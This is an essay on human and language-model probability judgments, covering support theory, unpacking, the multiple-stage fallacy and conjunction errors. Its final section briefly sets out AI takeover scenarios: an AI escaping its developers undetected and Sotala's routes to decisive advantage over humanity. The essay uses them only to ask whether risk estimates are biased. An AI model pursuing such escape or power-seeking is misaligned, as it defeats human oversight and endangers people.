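Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that large language models also departed from probability theory in ways that resembled human errors. The models' repeated answers varied most in the middle of the probability scale, as the Bayesian sampler predicts. This suggests that the pattern doesn't require human memory, although the models may have picked up human habits from the text they learned from.

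*Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes tests by Paleka and colleagues (2025), who checked whether models' related forecasts were consistent with each other, including forecasts of an event and its negation. They found substantial inconsistencies even in more capable models that reason at length before answering. More consistent models also made more accurate forecasts.

*Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on the law of total probability. Under this law, the probability that a flight is late must equal the probability of a storm and a late flight plus the probability of no storm and a late flight. The least coherent model was about 4.5 times as incoherent as the most coherent one. Persistent violations clustered on particular questions, were unrelated to reasoning length, and indicated that the answers were wrong.

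A single rate of random misreading would not produce this pattern. If someone judges all three probabilities directly, then under the noise model the judgments of the two parts will add up to d more than the judgment of the whole, on average, whatever the question is about. Violations that persist only on particular questions suggest that something about those questions, such as their wording, is responsible.

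*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) identifies a simpler cause. Forecasting systems usually put each question to a language model separately, so nothing ensures that the answers are consistent. In the paper's example, a system gives 40% to one election outcome and 50% to another that can't happen without the first. Similarly, when people judge one outcome each, none of them sees the total. *Revealed Rationality* cites a 2025 experiment in which training a language model with rewards for accurate forecasts also made its answers more consistent.

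## When listing examples lowers the judgment or leaves it unchanged

According to support theory, naming a component of an event can add support but never remove it. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues tested this in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (2004), with questions such as how likely a businessman is to do business with a European country. Naming typical members of the category, followed by "some other European country", left people's judgments unchanged, while naming atypical members lowered them. The researchers concluded that support theory in its existing form could not account for these results.

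Another of their questions was about causes of death, as Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai describe in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*. People judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease", although both phrases cover the same deaths.

### Weak examples that displace strong ones

Sloman and colleagues attribute the result to which examples come to mind. Someone who reads "a disease" thinks of typical diseases, perhaps heart disease, cancer and stroke, while someone who reads "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" thinks mainly of the three listed. The listed examples may therefore replace the ones a person would otherwise have thought of, rather than add to them as support theory assumes.

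Suppose heart disease has support of 30, cancer 25 and stroke 15, and all causes other than disease have a combined support of 30. The judged probability of death from disease is then 70/100, or 70%. Pneumonia, diabetes and cirrhosis have a combined support of 22. If people consider them as well as the first three diseases, the judgment rises to 92/122, or 75%. If people consider them instead of cancer and stroke, the support for disease is 30 + 22 = 52, and the judgment falls to 52/82, or 63%.

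On this account, listing typical examples should have no effect, because people would have thought of them anyway. An atypical example should raise the judgment if the evidence for it is stronger than the evidence for whatever it displaces, and Hadjichristidis and colleagues report that the 2004 study confirmed this too. So an atypical example lowers the judgment only if the evidence for it is weaker, as it might be for a far-fetched scenario in a question about AI catastrophe. Later studies found similar effects when people estimated how long a task would take or how much they would spend.

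Hadjichristidis and colleagues had already tested the idea in 2001 on 162 first-year students in Durham, England, and Greensboro, North Carolina. In one question, students read about Sarah, a happy and energetic eight-year-old who loves playing with her stuffed animals, and judged how likely she was to hate some types of pets. Some versions of the question named tarantulas, which such a child might well hate, and others named horses, which she probably wouldn't. Two other groups spent a minute studying a list of words that included "tarantulas" or "horses", supposedly for a memory test, and then answered the question without any examples.

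| Version of the question | Average judgment |
|---|---|
| No example | 56.2% |
| Likely example in the question | 57.3% |
| Unlikely example in the question | 44.6% |
| Likely example on the word list | 55.1% |
| Unlikely example on the word list | 55.0% |

Naming an unlikely example lowered the average judgment by almost 12 points, and this was the only version that differed reliably from the others. One of the two analyses also found weak evidence that likely examples raised the average slightly. The averages cover seven questions because the researchers dropped an eighth, whose examples the students rated the opposite way from what the researchers had expected.

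The word lists had no effect, so having an example fresh in memory was not enough to change the judgment. The example had to be part of what people were judging. This is some evidence against the idea that listing examples works by reminding people of them, although the students may not have connected a word they had memorized with a question about Sarah.

Perhaps people who read "tarantulas or some other types of pets" think the question is only about exotic pets. The researchers tried to prevent this by stating the alternative, "as opposed to loving all pets", in every version. That makes this misreading less likely, but some students may still have had a narrower set of animals in mind.

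### Adding evidence or averaging it

Listing examples did raise judgments in Rottenstreich and Tversky's questions about trial verdicts and homicides. Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that people add up the support for each component when they think about frequencies or reasons, as with a hung jury, but average it when they judge by resemblance, as with Sarah and her pets. Averaging lets a poor match lower the judgment of the whole description.

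A study by Rottenstreich, Lyle Brenner and Sanjay Sood fits this suggestion. After describing Linda to participants as an outspoken, socially conscious single woman, they found more support for "Linda is a journalist" than for "Linda is a journalist or a realtor", even though the second description includes every case covered by the first. If "journalist" has support of 60 and "realtor" 20, adding gives 80 and averaging gives 40, so only averaging gives the longer description less support than "journalist" alone. The effect disappeared when people judged a randomly selected American instead of Linda, presumably because they then thought about how common the jobs were.

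Lagnado and Sloman's *Inside and outside probability judgment* describes a related error that Maya Bar-Hillel and Efrat Neter found. Students read about Danielle, a sensitive and introspective woman who secretly wrote poetry in high school, and ranked subjects by how likely she was to be studying them. They tended to rank literature above the humanities, although literature is one of the humanities. Their rankings almost perfectly matched other students' rankings of how well each subject suited her.

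In Dasgupta and colleagues' model, the judgment depends on where people's thoughts start, so the model doesn't need a switch between adding and averaging. Someone who starts from stomach cancer, which is rare, soon moves on to other illnesses, many of which are not gastrointestinal, and so judges gastrointestinal disease less likely. In the task with hidden objects, where typical examples could raise the judgment, atypical ones lowered it.

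The model also covers two related findings. People judge a hypothesis to be more likely when its alternatives include implausible ones, which Paul Windschitl and John Chambers called the dud alternative effect. Support theory predicts the opposite, because every extra alternative should strengthen the other side. Philip Fernbach and colleagues found that evidence for a weak cause can make an outcome seem less likely. For example, learning that a patient's grandmother had stomach cancer should slightly raise the probability that the patient has some gastrointestinal disease. In the model, this information lowers the judged probability if people have little time to think, because they start from stomach cancer.

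### Similar and diverse examples

If examples guide what people think of, how well they represent the whole category should matter. Hadjichristidis and colleagues borrowed this idea from research on how people generalize. People are less willing to conclude that all animals share an anatomical feature when told that tigers, lions and jaguars have it than when told that tigers, chimps and mice do. The more varied list has better coverage, meaning that any other animal is likely to resemble at least one of its members.

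The researchers tested this with 1,115 people, mostly young Italians. Some judged the probability that an Italian businessman would travel to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague, or some other European city" in the next month. Others read "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki, or some other European city". Earlier ratings had shown that the cities in the two lists were about equally typical and likely as destinations, so the main difference was that the cities named in the first list are all in Eastern Europe.

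Descriptions with diverse examples received higher judgments in all four comparisons.

| Experiment | Similar examples | Diverse examples | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 events, 56 people | 49% | 55% | 0.61 |
| 12 events, 131 people | 49% | 54% | 0.43 |
| Owning a car or having been ill, 494 people | 61% | 66% | 0.23 |
| Lottery, 297 people | 3.68 out of 6 | 3.98 out of 6 | 0.26 |

The percentages were converted from an 11-point scale running from 0% to 100%. The difference was about 5 or 6 percentage points each time. The smaller effect sizes come from the larger experiments.

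The first experiment also had a packed group of 30 people, who saw no examples. Their average fell between the other two groups' averages, which were less than 6 points apart, so neither kind of list can have moved the average far. The researchers had made no prediction about this group, because a list's effect depends on how typical and how well supported its examples are.

They then checked whether people had misread the question. A person who sees three Eastern European cities might reasonably think the question is about Eastern Europe, in which case a lower answer would be correct. In a separate experiment, 102 people read predictions such as "Maria went on vacation to Austria, Germany, Switzerland or some other European country" and decided whether facts such as a trip to Spain supported them. People given diverse examples classified every fact correctly for an average of 10.6 of the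 12 predictions, compared with 9.6 for people given similar examples.

There was some misreading, but the researchers traced it to three of the twelve events, all with vague categories such as "scientific field". When they went back to the first two experiments, they found that the advantage of diverse examples did not differ reliably between these three events and the other nine. They had also made the test a hard one by using facts that resembled the diverse examples and were therefore easier for people who had seen those examples.

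A lottery question left even less room for misreading. A person had bought every ticket numbered above 50 out of 100, so the chance of winning was exactly 50%. People judged the chance higher when the question mentioned tickets 57, 74 and 89 "or any other of their lottery tickets" than when it mentioned 70, 72 and 74. The first list covers the person's tickets better. On average, their tickets are about 4 numbers away from the nearest one on that list, compared with 11 for the second list.

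The researchers tested whether diverse examples raise probability judgments by helping people recall more of the category. They gave participants 45 seconds to list illnesses or car models. People who had seen diverse examples listed about as many as the others (5.4 compared with 5.2) and found it no easier. Their answers came from slightly more subcategories (3.0 compared with 2.8), but this did not account for their higher probability judgments. Better recall could still be part of the explanation, because what people can list afterwards may be a poor guide to what they had in mind while judging.

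Hadjichristidis and colleagues offer two other explanations without choosing between them. People may judge an event likely if the cases they imagine are close to one listed in the question, which happens more often with a diverse list. Or a diverse set may look more like the category it comes from. Neither support theory nor the 2004 account predicts the effect, since both describe the effect of each example separately.

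### Detail that makes an event seem complicated

A list might lower a judgment even if all its examples are strong. In the six studies of *Unpacking Unpacking*, Redden and Frederick (2011) found that unpacking often made an event seem less likely, especially when people already had the details in mind. They attribute this to fluency, the ease with which people take in a description. In their account, added detail reduces fluency, and people treat the extra effort as a sign that the event is improbable.

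Rolling a die shows how this differs from displacement. "An even number" and "a two, a four or a six" mean the same thing, and people already know which numbers are even. The list is complete, so it can't displace a stronger example. If people still judge the longer phrase less likely, its complexity is a plausible cause.

Redden and Frederick see fluency as working against the other effects of a list rather than replacing them. A list may remind people of a possibility and also make the event feel complicated. The judgment should then rise if the reminder has the larger effect, as it might for a hung jury, and fall if there was nothing to be reminded of. This could explain why the results for rewording are so mixed, but it also makes the outcome hard to predict without measuring both effects.

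### Lists that come with small probabilities

Karmarkar and Kupor gave people a list with the probabilities already filled in. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) describes one of Karmarkar and Kupor's 13 experiments, in which participants read that every person had a 58% chance of getting a flea bite that causes an infection. One group read that the whole 58% came from a single kind of flea. Another read that seven kinds were responsible, with 8% from one, 10% from another and so on. Both groups then used a slider to rate how likely people were to get the infection "in total".

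The group that saw seven small figures gave lower ratings, and the same pattern appeared in the other experiments. Karmarkar and Kupor proposed that small probabilities prompt people to think that the outcome is unlikely.

Ingendahl and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that most people had given ratings near the correct total, while a small group had given very low ones. In many of the experiments, this small group accounted for much of the difference in the averages. Someone who averages the seven figures instead of adding them gets about 8%, which would explain a very low rating.

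Their own experiments support this. In a replication with 192 people, those who mentioned the 58% when explaining their ratings showed no effect, though they may have come up with these explanations after making the ratings. In larger experiments, the effect size was 0.70 with the original materials, 0.23 with an added pie chart, and zero when people had first worked through a similar problem about the share of a town's residents who own a car.

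Confusion doesn't explain everything, however. In a scenario about vitamin B12, 21 small probabilities added up to 96%, but the text never gave the total. A pie chart reduced the effect size only from 1.39 to 0.87. Many people may have given up on adding 21 numbers, or the small figures may really have made the harm seem remote.

These participants combined numbers that someone else supplied, whereas people in support theory's experiments estimate the probabilities themselves. Someone reading a table of small risks may therefore infer a lower total than the table implies, even if the person who wrote it judged each risk too high.

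### Two opposite answers that fall short of 100%

The lower judgments above came from changing how a question describes an event. Separate judgments of a hypothesis and its negation can also total less than 100%, which is a more basic problem for support theory. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz (1999), cited by Hadjichristidis and colleagues (2001), found this when both possibilities had little support.

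Suppose one group judges the probability that the first of two obscure rivers is longer, and another group judges the probability that the second is longer. Both groups know that the lengths differ. Each group finds hardly any reason to favour the river it was asked about and answers 40%, so the two judgments add up to 80%.

Support theory's formula can't produce this total, because it depends only on the ratio of the two supports. Two equally supported rivers get 50% each, however weak the evidence is.

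The total can fall below 100% if the wording changes between the two questions. For example, Joe's flight to Miami might have support of 60 when packed and 80 when unpacked, and not flying might have 40 when packed and 60 when unpacked. One group could weigh the packed flight against the unpacked alternative and answer 60/120, or 50%. Another could weigh packed "not flying" against the unpacked flight and answer 40/120, or 33%. These answers add up to 83%. But this requires each question to list the components of its alternative, while the river example needs no such list.

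The other way out is to drop the assumption that people treat the two sides alike. An extension of support theory from 2001 did this by revising the basic equation. A simple way to build in such an asymmetry is to give the alternative a weight, v:

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + v × s(B))

With equal support on both sides, the two judgments total 2/(1 + v). If v is 1, the total is 100%, as in the original theory. If v is 1.5, each judgment is 40% and the total is 80%, as with the rivers. If v is 0.8, the total is 111%. In the experiments that accompanied the extension, some totals were above 100% and others were below, and the revised equation predicted people's probabilities from their ratings of the evidence more accurately than the original did. An extra parameter usually improves a model's fit, but the original equation can only produce a total of 100% if both questions use the same descriptions.

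The judged probabilities that something is true and that it is false can total more than 100% when there is strong evidence on both sides. Lagnado and Sloman describe a study by Kimihiko Yamagishi (2002) in which people read about Rhonda, who is deeply concerned with discrimination and social justice but also pro-life and very active in her church. People's judgments of the probability that she belonged to a group, such as feminist bank tellers, closely followed how similar she seemed to its members, while their judgments that she did not belong followed how dissimilar she seemed. Rhonda has many features that fit such a group and many that don't, so both probabilities could be high, and they sometimes totalled more than 100%.

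These studies suggest that people focus on what the question asks about and only partly consider the evidence on the other side. The judged probabilities of the two answers then tend to add up to less than 100% when there is little evidence for either and more than 100% when there is plenty for both. Binary complementarity remains a good approximation for many questions, including the one the Toronto students answered about surviving a hospital stay, but it doesn't hold as strictly as support theory requires.

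### What happens under which conditions

| Questions | What people see | Direction found |
|---|---|---|
| One | Typical examples and a residual category | Usually little or no change |
| One | Atypical examples with weak support | Lower |
| One | Atypical examples with strong support | Higher |
| One | A component that people may have overlooked, such as a hung jury | Higher |
| One | Details that people already had in mind | Often lower |
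| One | Diverse instead of similar examples | Higher than with similar examples; the packed description came in between |
| One | A small probability for each cause | Lower on average, often because of a minority |
| Two, asked separately | A hypothesis and its negation | Usually about 100% in total; sometimes less with little evidence, or more with conflicting evidence |
| Several, asked separately | Three or more cases that cover every possibility | Usually more than 100% in total |

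The excess from adding up separate judgments is the best supported of these results, far better supported than a rise from rewording one question. Lagnado and Sloman agree, describing explicit subadditivity as well supported and implicit subadditivity as not. Steven Sloman led the 2004 study, so he is not a neutral judge, but other researchers' results agree with him. Fox and Clemen found no rise when they named four business schools in a single question. Dasgupta and colleagues found a rise with hidden objects, but it did not recur in their second experiment. Hadjichristidis and colleagues report that they consistently found no rise in a series of studies, even with well-supported examples. By contrast, the excess from separate judgments appeared among physicians, lawyers and nearly all the participants in the study of college majors.

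Neglect of the residual, a pull toward equal shares and random noise all tend to raise the sum of separate judgments, so the excess doesn't depend on any one of them being the right explanation. Listing examples within a single question has a less consistent effect, because the list can raise the judgment by reminding people of something, or lower it by displacing a better example or making the event feel complicated.

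## Why a chain of required steps is also a list of ways to fail

People often estimate the chance of a demanding outcome by listing every step that has to go right, giving each one a probability and multiplying the probabilities. Each step is also something that could go wrong, so listing the steps unpacks the outcome's failure.

### Dividing failure by where it first happens

Suppose a student who wants to spend a year abroad needs a university place, then a visa, then a grant. Each has an 80% chance if the earlier steps have gone well. The plan can fail in three ways that don't overlap, because it can fail for the first time at only one step:

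- no place: 20%
- a place but no visa: 0.8 × 20% = 16%
- a place and a visa but no grant: 0.8 × 0.8 × 20% = 12.8%

These add up to 48.8%, which leaves 51.2% for success, the same as 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8. For any number of steps,

P(failure) = (1 − p1) + p1(1 − p2) + p1p2(1 − p3) + … = 1 − p1p2…pn

where each p is the probability of a step given that all the earlier steps have happened. "Fails first at step 1", "fails first at step 2" and so on are therefore a complete list of the components of "fails".

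Support theory predicts that listing the ways a plan can fail will lower the judged probability of success, because the list increases the support for failure. Suppose success has support of 40 and each of three ways of failing has support of 20, but people give the packed description "the plan fails" support of only 30 instead of 60. They will judge the probability of success to be 40/70, or 57%. If the list restores the missing support, the judgment falls to 40/100, or 40%.

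Someone who judges the steps one at a time, giving every way of failing its full support, gets the same figure. At the first step, failure has support of 20 and everything else has 80, so the student has an 80% chance of passing. The chances of then passing the second and third steps are 60/80 and 40/60, and the product of all three is 40%.

The prediction assumes that naming components adds support, but the evidence for this is weak when only the wording of a question changes. Asking about each component separately has a much more reliable effect, and people who build a chain also answer a separate question about every step.

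### Twenty-four ways for cryonics to fail

Cryonics is the freezing of people's brains after death in the hope that someone will one day revive them. In *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*, the blogger Jeff Kaufman (2012) describes asking members of a local group from LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, how likely it was to work. He took them through 24 possible causes of failure, the last of which was "other". For example, you might die in a way that prevents prompt freezing, your relatives might refuse, the company might go out of business, or nobody might ever develop the technology to read a frozen brain.

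People estimated the chance that each entry would happen and prevent their revival, assuming everything earlier on the list had gone well. They settled on their answers before sharing them.

| Person | Odds of success | Chance of success | Equal chance of failure per entry that gives this total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly | 1:2 | 65% | 2% |
| Jim | 1:5 | 20% | 6% |
| Mick | 1:9 | 11% | 9% |
| Julia | 1:23 | 4% | 12% |
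| Ben | 1:44 | 2% | 15% |
| Jeff Kaufman | 1:1500 | 0.07% | 26% |

Kaufman's odds mean one chance in the number given, with Kelly's rounded up from 1.5. The last column shows how much a long chain magnifies disagreement. Kelly's and Kaufman's answers are equivalent to 2% and 26% for each entry, but their totals differ by a factor of almost a thousand.

Much of Kaufman's pessimism comes from one entry, a 95% chance that current freezing methods don't preserve enough of the brain even when carried out perfectly. The others gave between 0% and 60%. A neuroscientist's comment about damage to the connections between brain cells had persuaded him. Without that entry, his estimate of the chance of success would have been about 1 in 75.

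Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, objected in the comments. Kaufman later wrote in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that Yudkowsky considered the model an "unpacking" trick that exploited a bias to lower the total. The answers from the bus can't show whether he was right. Everyone worked through the same list, so the list doesn't explain why their answers differed, and no second group was asked only whether cryonics would work.

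Kaufman's own change of mind comes closer. In a reply to Yudkowsky, he recalls that two friends had mostly convinced him that cryonics was worthwhile, but he became much more sceptical after estimating the steps. An unpacking bias would produce this change, but so would correcting earlier overoptimism by thinking about the obstacles, which is how Kaufman sees it. He argues that estimating each step in a chain protects people from the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect one's plans to go more smoothly than they do. He also denies that he wanted a low answer, saying he had chosen a threshold in advance and would have signed up if his final estimate had exceeded it.

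Kaufman's first version did have a fault of the kind Yudkowsky suspected. It contained several "other" entries, whereas the 2012 list had only one. Kaufman accepts that together these entries implied a 75% chance of failure for unnamed reasons. Four entries at 29% each would produce that total. Each estimate might look reasonable by itself, but few people would answer 75% if asked once about all the unnamed reasons together.

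The wording of the entries could matter too. The economist Robin Hanson had listed what must go right for cryonics to work, which might be expected to raise the overall estimate, whereas Kaufman listed what could go wrong. Under support theory the wording should make no difference, because the judged chances that a company survives and that it goes under add up to 100%. Where the evidence is thin, though, people sometimes give both sides less than half. A list of failures can then produce the higher estimate, because someone who answers 45% to either version of a question gets 0.45³ = 9% for three steps worded positively and 0.55³ = 17% for the same steps worded as failures.

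### Refusing to go above 99% or below 1%

A long chain can give a low total even if every answer sounds confident. If nobody goes above 99% for any step, a chain of 100 steps gives at most

0.99^100 = 37%

If nobody goes below 1% for any route by which an outcome could come about, 100 independent routes give at least

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

The two figures add up to 100% because they come from the same calculation. For an outcome not to happen, all 100 routes to it must fail, which makes a chain of 100 steps.

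A post by TFD on the Effective Altruism Forum, *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, also argues that slight overestimates add up across a long list of mutually exclusive routes. It adds that people rarely write out the sum. They more often call the case for something "disjunctive", meaning that it could happen in many ways, and leave the reader to imagine a high total. As the post acknowledges, the total is too high only if the entries are, so a long list alone doesn't show an error.

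Keeping every probability estimate between 1% and 99% causes the largest errors when the steps depend on each other. Suppose a single event with a 99% chance decides all 100 steps. Once the first step has happened, the rest are certain, so the outcome also has a 99% chance. A person who never goes above 99% will give each later step 99% instead of 100%, and multiplying the 100 estimates gives 37%. If 100 alternative routes to an outcome all depend on one event with a 1% chance, the true total is 1%, but a person who gives each route a 1% chance even after the others have failed will get 63%.

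The low answers on the bus had little to do with a refusal to go above 99%. With all 24 entries at 99%, the total would still have been 79%, higher than anyone's. People could also call something impossible, which Kaufman entered as 0%. A limit of 95% would have mattered much more, because it would have capped the total at 29% (0.95^24).

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In 2016 Yudkowsky wrote that people reasoning about such chains are prone to what he named the multiple-stage fallacy. They list the stages leading to an outcome, assign a probability to each, multiply, and get a result that is far too low. He had previously called this the "conjunction fallacy fallacy", because people commit it while trying to avoid the better-known error of giving a detailed story too high a probability.

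His main example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver named six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. A 50% chance of passing each stage implied about a 2% chance of winning. By the following March, Trump had passed four. At 50% each, the two remaining stages implied a 25% chance, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

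Yudkowsky blames three errors. People may use the probability a stage seems to have today instead of its probability if every earlier stage has succeeded. They may list a stage as required because they overlook other ways to reach the outcome. And they tend to give probabilities near the middle of the scale, so adding stages can push almost any overall probability towards zero. Someone who already doubts the outcome will be tempted to add more stages.

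Multiplying today's probabilities for each stage can produce a very large error. For example, a newcomer's campaign might have a 10% chance of being strong, with a 95% chance of passing each of five stages, and a 90% chance of being weak, with a 20% chance of passing each. Seen from the start, each stage has a pass probability of 27.5%, and multiplying five of these gives 0.16%. The true chance of passing all five is 7.8%, about fifty times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the campaign is strong. After four successes, the campaign is almost certainly strong, and its chance of passing the fifth stage is 94%.

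Yudkowsky suspects that even people who know this rule don't apply it fully, because an imagined surprise changes their minds less than a real one. To match the markets of March 2016, someone in August 2015 would have had to say that if Trump got that far, he would have about a 90% chance of winning enough delegates and then an 80% chance of winning the convention, which would have sounded overconfident.

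Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later entry on a site of explanatory articles, is more cautious and calls the fallacy "purported". It also uses the case to illustrate the second error, because Trump won so many delegates that the convention fight in Silver's sixth stage never took place.

The Silver example is weaker evidence than it looks. The market prices reflected everything that had happened by March, including how Trump's rivals were doing, and not just that he had passed four stages. A mistake about the last two stages also doesn't show that the total was too low. Even if their joint probability was 74%, the 2% forecast would be right if Trump had a 2.7% chance of passing the first four, or about 40% for each. Yudkowsky allows that a low figure in advance might not have been crazy. He also chose a forecast that had already gone wrong, and a fair test would include chains whose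 low totals turned out to be justified.

Kaufman made a similar complaint after Yudkowsky called his cryonics model "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". He pointed out that his probabilities were conditional, as a footnote had explained. He had left out alternative routes because he thought they added almost nothing; he gave physical revival of the frozen body less than a 0.1% chance. But he agreed that it is very hard to think as if one had really seen the earlier steps succeed, and he saw this as a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

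A commenter on Yudkowsky's post used Kaufman's figures to show how hard it is to adjust each estimate for the success of earlier steps. The figures implied only about a 3% chance that someone's freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become large and successful. The commenter estimated that nine of the ten remaining chances of failure would then be lower. Few people could make such adjustments consistently across two dozen entries.

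Kaufman's example of a chain that works is the conversion funnel, which businesses use to predict how many website visitors will buy something. If 20% of visitors click on a product, 25% of those put it in their basket and half of those pay, the predicted purchase rate is 2.5%. Kaufman reports that such estimates are much more accurate than guesses at the overall rate. A business with past data can measure each rate among people who completed the previous step, so it doesn't have to imagine a surprising world. Nobody has comparable data on cryonics or on a candidate unlike any before.

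### Testing the symmetry with random noise

The noise model also accounts for Yudkowsky's third error, the pull towards the middle, because the average judgment it predicts for a true probability p is (1 − 2d)p + d. With d at 0.05, people would on average judge a step with a 95% chance of success to have a 90.5% chance. Ten such steps should all succeed with probability 0.95^10 = 60%, but multiplying the average judgments gives 0.905^10 = 37%.

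The same noise has the opposite effect on unlikely steps.

| Steps | True chance of the outcome | Product of the reported steps | Answer to one question about the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 95% | 60% | 37% | 59% |
| Five at 80% | 33% | 27% | 34% |
| Six at 50% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 6.4% |
| Three at 20% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 5.7% |

A chain can therefore give a total that is too low or too high. If the noise is symmetrical, the total is too low when the steps are likely and too high when they are unlikely. Noise doesn't change the total for Silver's six stages, because each is at 50%. One nearly impossible step can make the total too high even when many other steps are likely. Nine steps of 95% and one of 1% have a true product of 0.6%, but the reported figures give 2.4%.

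In the last two columns, the chain gives a lower figure than the single question in every row, and in this model it always will. Both figures are linear in each step's probability, so it is enough to check the cases where every step is either certain or impossible. If all n steps are certain, the chain gives (1 − d)^n and the single question gives 1 − d. If any step is impossible, the chain gives at most d and the single question gives d. The chain's figure can still be too high even though it is lower than the single question's.

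These products assume that the errors in different steps are independent. They also use the formula for simple probabilities, although the noise model predicts larger errors for conditional ones, such as the estimate of 55% for an 80% chance of ice on a frosty day. The estimate for a chain of likely steps could therefore be even further below the true value.

The pull towards the middle can be stronger than a d of 0.05 implies. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, had 29 students in Basel watch draws from boxes of marbles, then judge the chance of drawing a particular kind. The average judgment was about 83% for boxes in which 95% of the marbles were solid-coloured, and 32% for a box in which 20% were. If someone judged each of ten 95% steps at 83% and multiplied the results, they would put the chance of completing all ten at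 16% instead of 60%.

### What people say about the conjunction as a whole

The same students also judged pairs, such as a solid marble from one box and a striped marble from another. Their answers were too high by 17 or 18 percentage points on average, far more than noise of this kind would usually produce. Nilsson and colleagues think that people average the two probabilities, with more weight on the lower one, when they should multiply. With the weight of 0.8 that they used, chances of 50% and 80% give

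0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 80% = 56%

The correct answer is 40%. The average of two numbers is never lower than the smaller number, so averaging produces the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge "A and B" more probable than one of them alone.

The best-known case comes from Tversky and Kahneman, who asked about Linda, the outspoken, socially conscious woman in the question about journalists and realtors. Most participants ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. They again appear to have judged by resemblance, because the feminist detail fits her better. A chain of steps that makes a good story could seem more likely for the same reason, until someone multiplies the probabilities of the steps.

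People also overestimate the probability of conjunctions of random events, which have no story to mislead them. In *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, Fischhoff (1985) showed people at the University of Oregon sets of three spinners and asked them for the probability that all three arrows would land in the black.

| Chance on each spinner | True chance for all three | Average judgment |
|---|---|---|
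| 50% | 12.5% | 34% |
| 25% | 1.6% | 13% |
| 12.5% | 0.2% | 8% |

A single rate of random misreading doesn't fit these answers, because the first row would need a d of about 0.29 and the last about 0.08. People also judged individual spinners fairly accurately, so their errors seem to come from how they combined the probabilities. At least once, 78% of participants judged a set to be more probable than its least likely spinner. The marble experiment also counts against noise as the main cause, since students whose answers varied more did not commit the conjunction fallacy more often. With so few students, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate link.

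In one version of the spinner task, Fischhoff told people that a lottery used the spinners one at a time and ended at the first miss. This description draws attention to every point of failure, as a chain of required steps does, but it had no consistent effect on people's estimates. Another version presented the spinners as a leak from a landfill, a person's exposure to the chemicals and an illness caused by that exposure. The estimates were again much too high. Seeing every step evidently doesn't make people lower their estimates enough.

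People underestimated the chance of success when any one of several routes would do. When asked for the chance that at least one of twelve single spinners would land in the black, they gave an average of 67%, but their own estimates for the individual spinners implied 99.6%. Fischhoff points out that this is the same error as overestimating a chain of required steps, because they overestimated the chance of twelve misses in a row.

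These results help Kaufman's case, because if people overrate a conjunction when they judge it as a whole, a chain that gives a lower figure may be correcting a mistake rather than introducing one. The second marble experiment supports this. Nilsson and colleagues let 20 students see their own estimates for the single draws while they judged the pairs, and another 21 relied on memory. The average excess was 8 percentage points with the estimates in view and 20 without them. Multiplication described the judgments of 10 of the 20 students who saw their estimates at least as well as averaging did, compared with 3 of the 21 who relied on memory.

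The order of the questions also matters for real events. In *The Probabilities of Unique Events*, 39 people estimated the chances of one-off events and of their conjunctions. Their answers broke the rules of probability in 62% of trials when they judged the conjunction first, and in 51% when they judged it after the individual events.

### Where chains and lists part ways

Errors in judging routes that don't overlap add up and can push the total past 100%, whereas an error in judging one step of a chain multiplies the total. Judging a 95% step at 90.5% lowers the total by about 4.5 points if the other steps are almost certain, but by only about 0.05 points if their combined probability is 1%. The total can never fall below zero, however many steps there are.

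The symmetry is exact only when the routes are independent and people combine them by multiplying the chances that each one fails. Ten routes with a 5% chance each have a 40% chance that at least one succeeds. With d at 0.05, people report 9.5% for each route, which raises the combined estimate to 63%. That is exactly as far above the true value as the estimate for the chain of ten 95% steps was below its true value.

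Estimating a chain also requires conditional probabilities, which a list of mutually exclusive routes does not. Someone can judge each route from what they know today, but they must judge the fifth step of a chain as if the first four had succeeded, some of them perhaps against expectation. If success at one step makes the next more likely and they don't allow for this, their estimate for the whole chain will be too low, even if they have no tendency to answer near the middle. If success at one step makes the next harder, for example by provoking opponents, the same mistake makes the estimate too high.

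No experiment appears to have tested unpacking on a chain of this kind. Fischhoff's landfill experiment comes closest, but its three steps were independent, the spinners fixed their probabilities, and nobody judged the risk of illness without seeing the steps. A proper test would ask one group for the chance of a real outcome, show a second group the steps before asking the same question, and have a third group judge the chance of each step assuming the earlier ones had happened. It would also vary the number of steps and use outcomes whose frequency the researchers could check. The claim that chains lower estimates therefore rests on arithmetic, experiments with simpler questions, and a few disputed cases like cryonics and the 2016 nomination.

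## Whether lists of routes to AI catastrophe inflate the total

Critics of the argument that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe often describe the risk as a chain of steps, in which an AI system would have to escape from its developers, become powerful enough to take over the world, and do so before anyone noticed. Sotala (2016) replied in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* that the risk is "disjunctive", because there are several routes to disaster and any one of them could be enough.

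Both descriptions can be accurate, since each condition for survival, if unmet, is a way to fail. Under support theory, the effect of a list depends on which outcome it unpacks. Listing ways for a catastrophe to happen should raise its judged probability, and listing ways to avoid one should lower it.

### Which outcome each list unpacks

Sotala listed four ways AI systems could gain a decisive advantage over humanity. Computers might become very fast before anyone wrote software that made full use of them, so the first program to do so could run in thousands or millions of copies. Machines might design ever faster machines, or they might design ever more intelligent ones. Or companies might hand over more and more work to AI systems until those systems controlled large parts of society.

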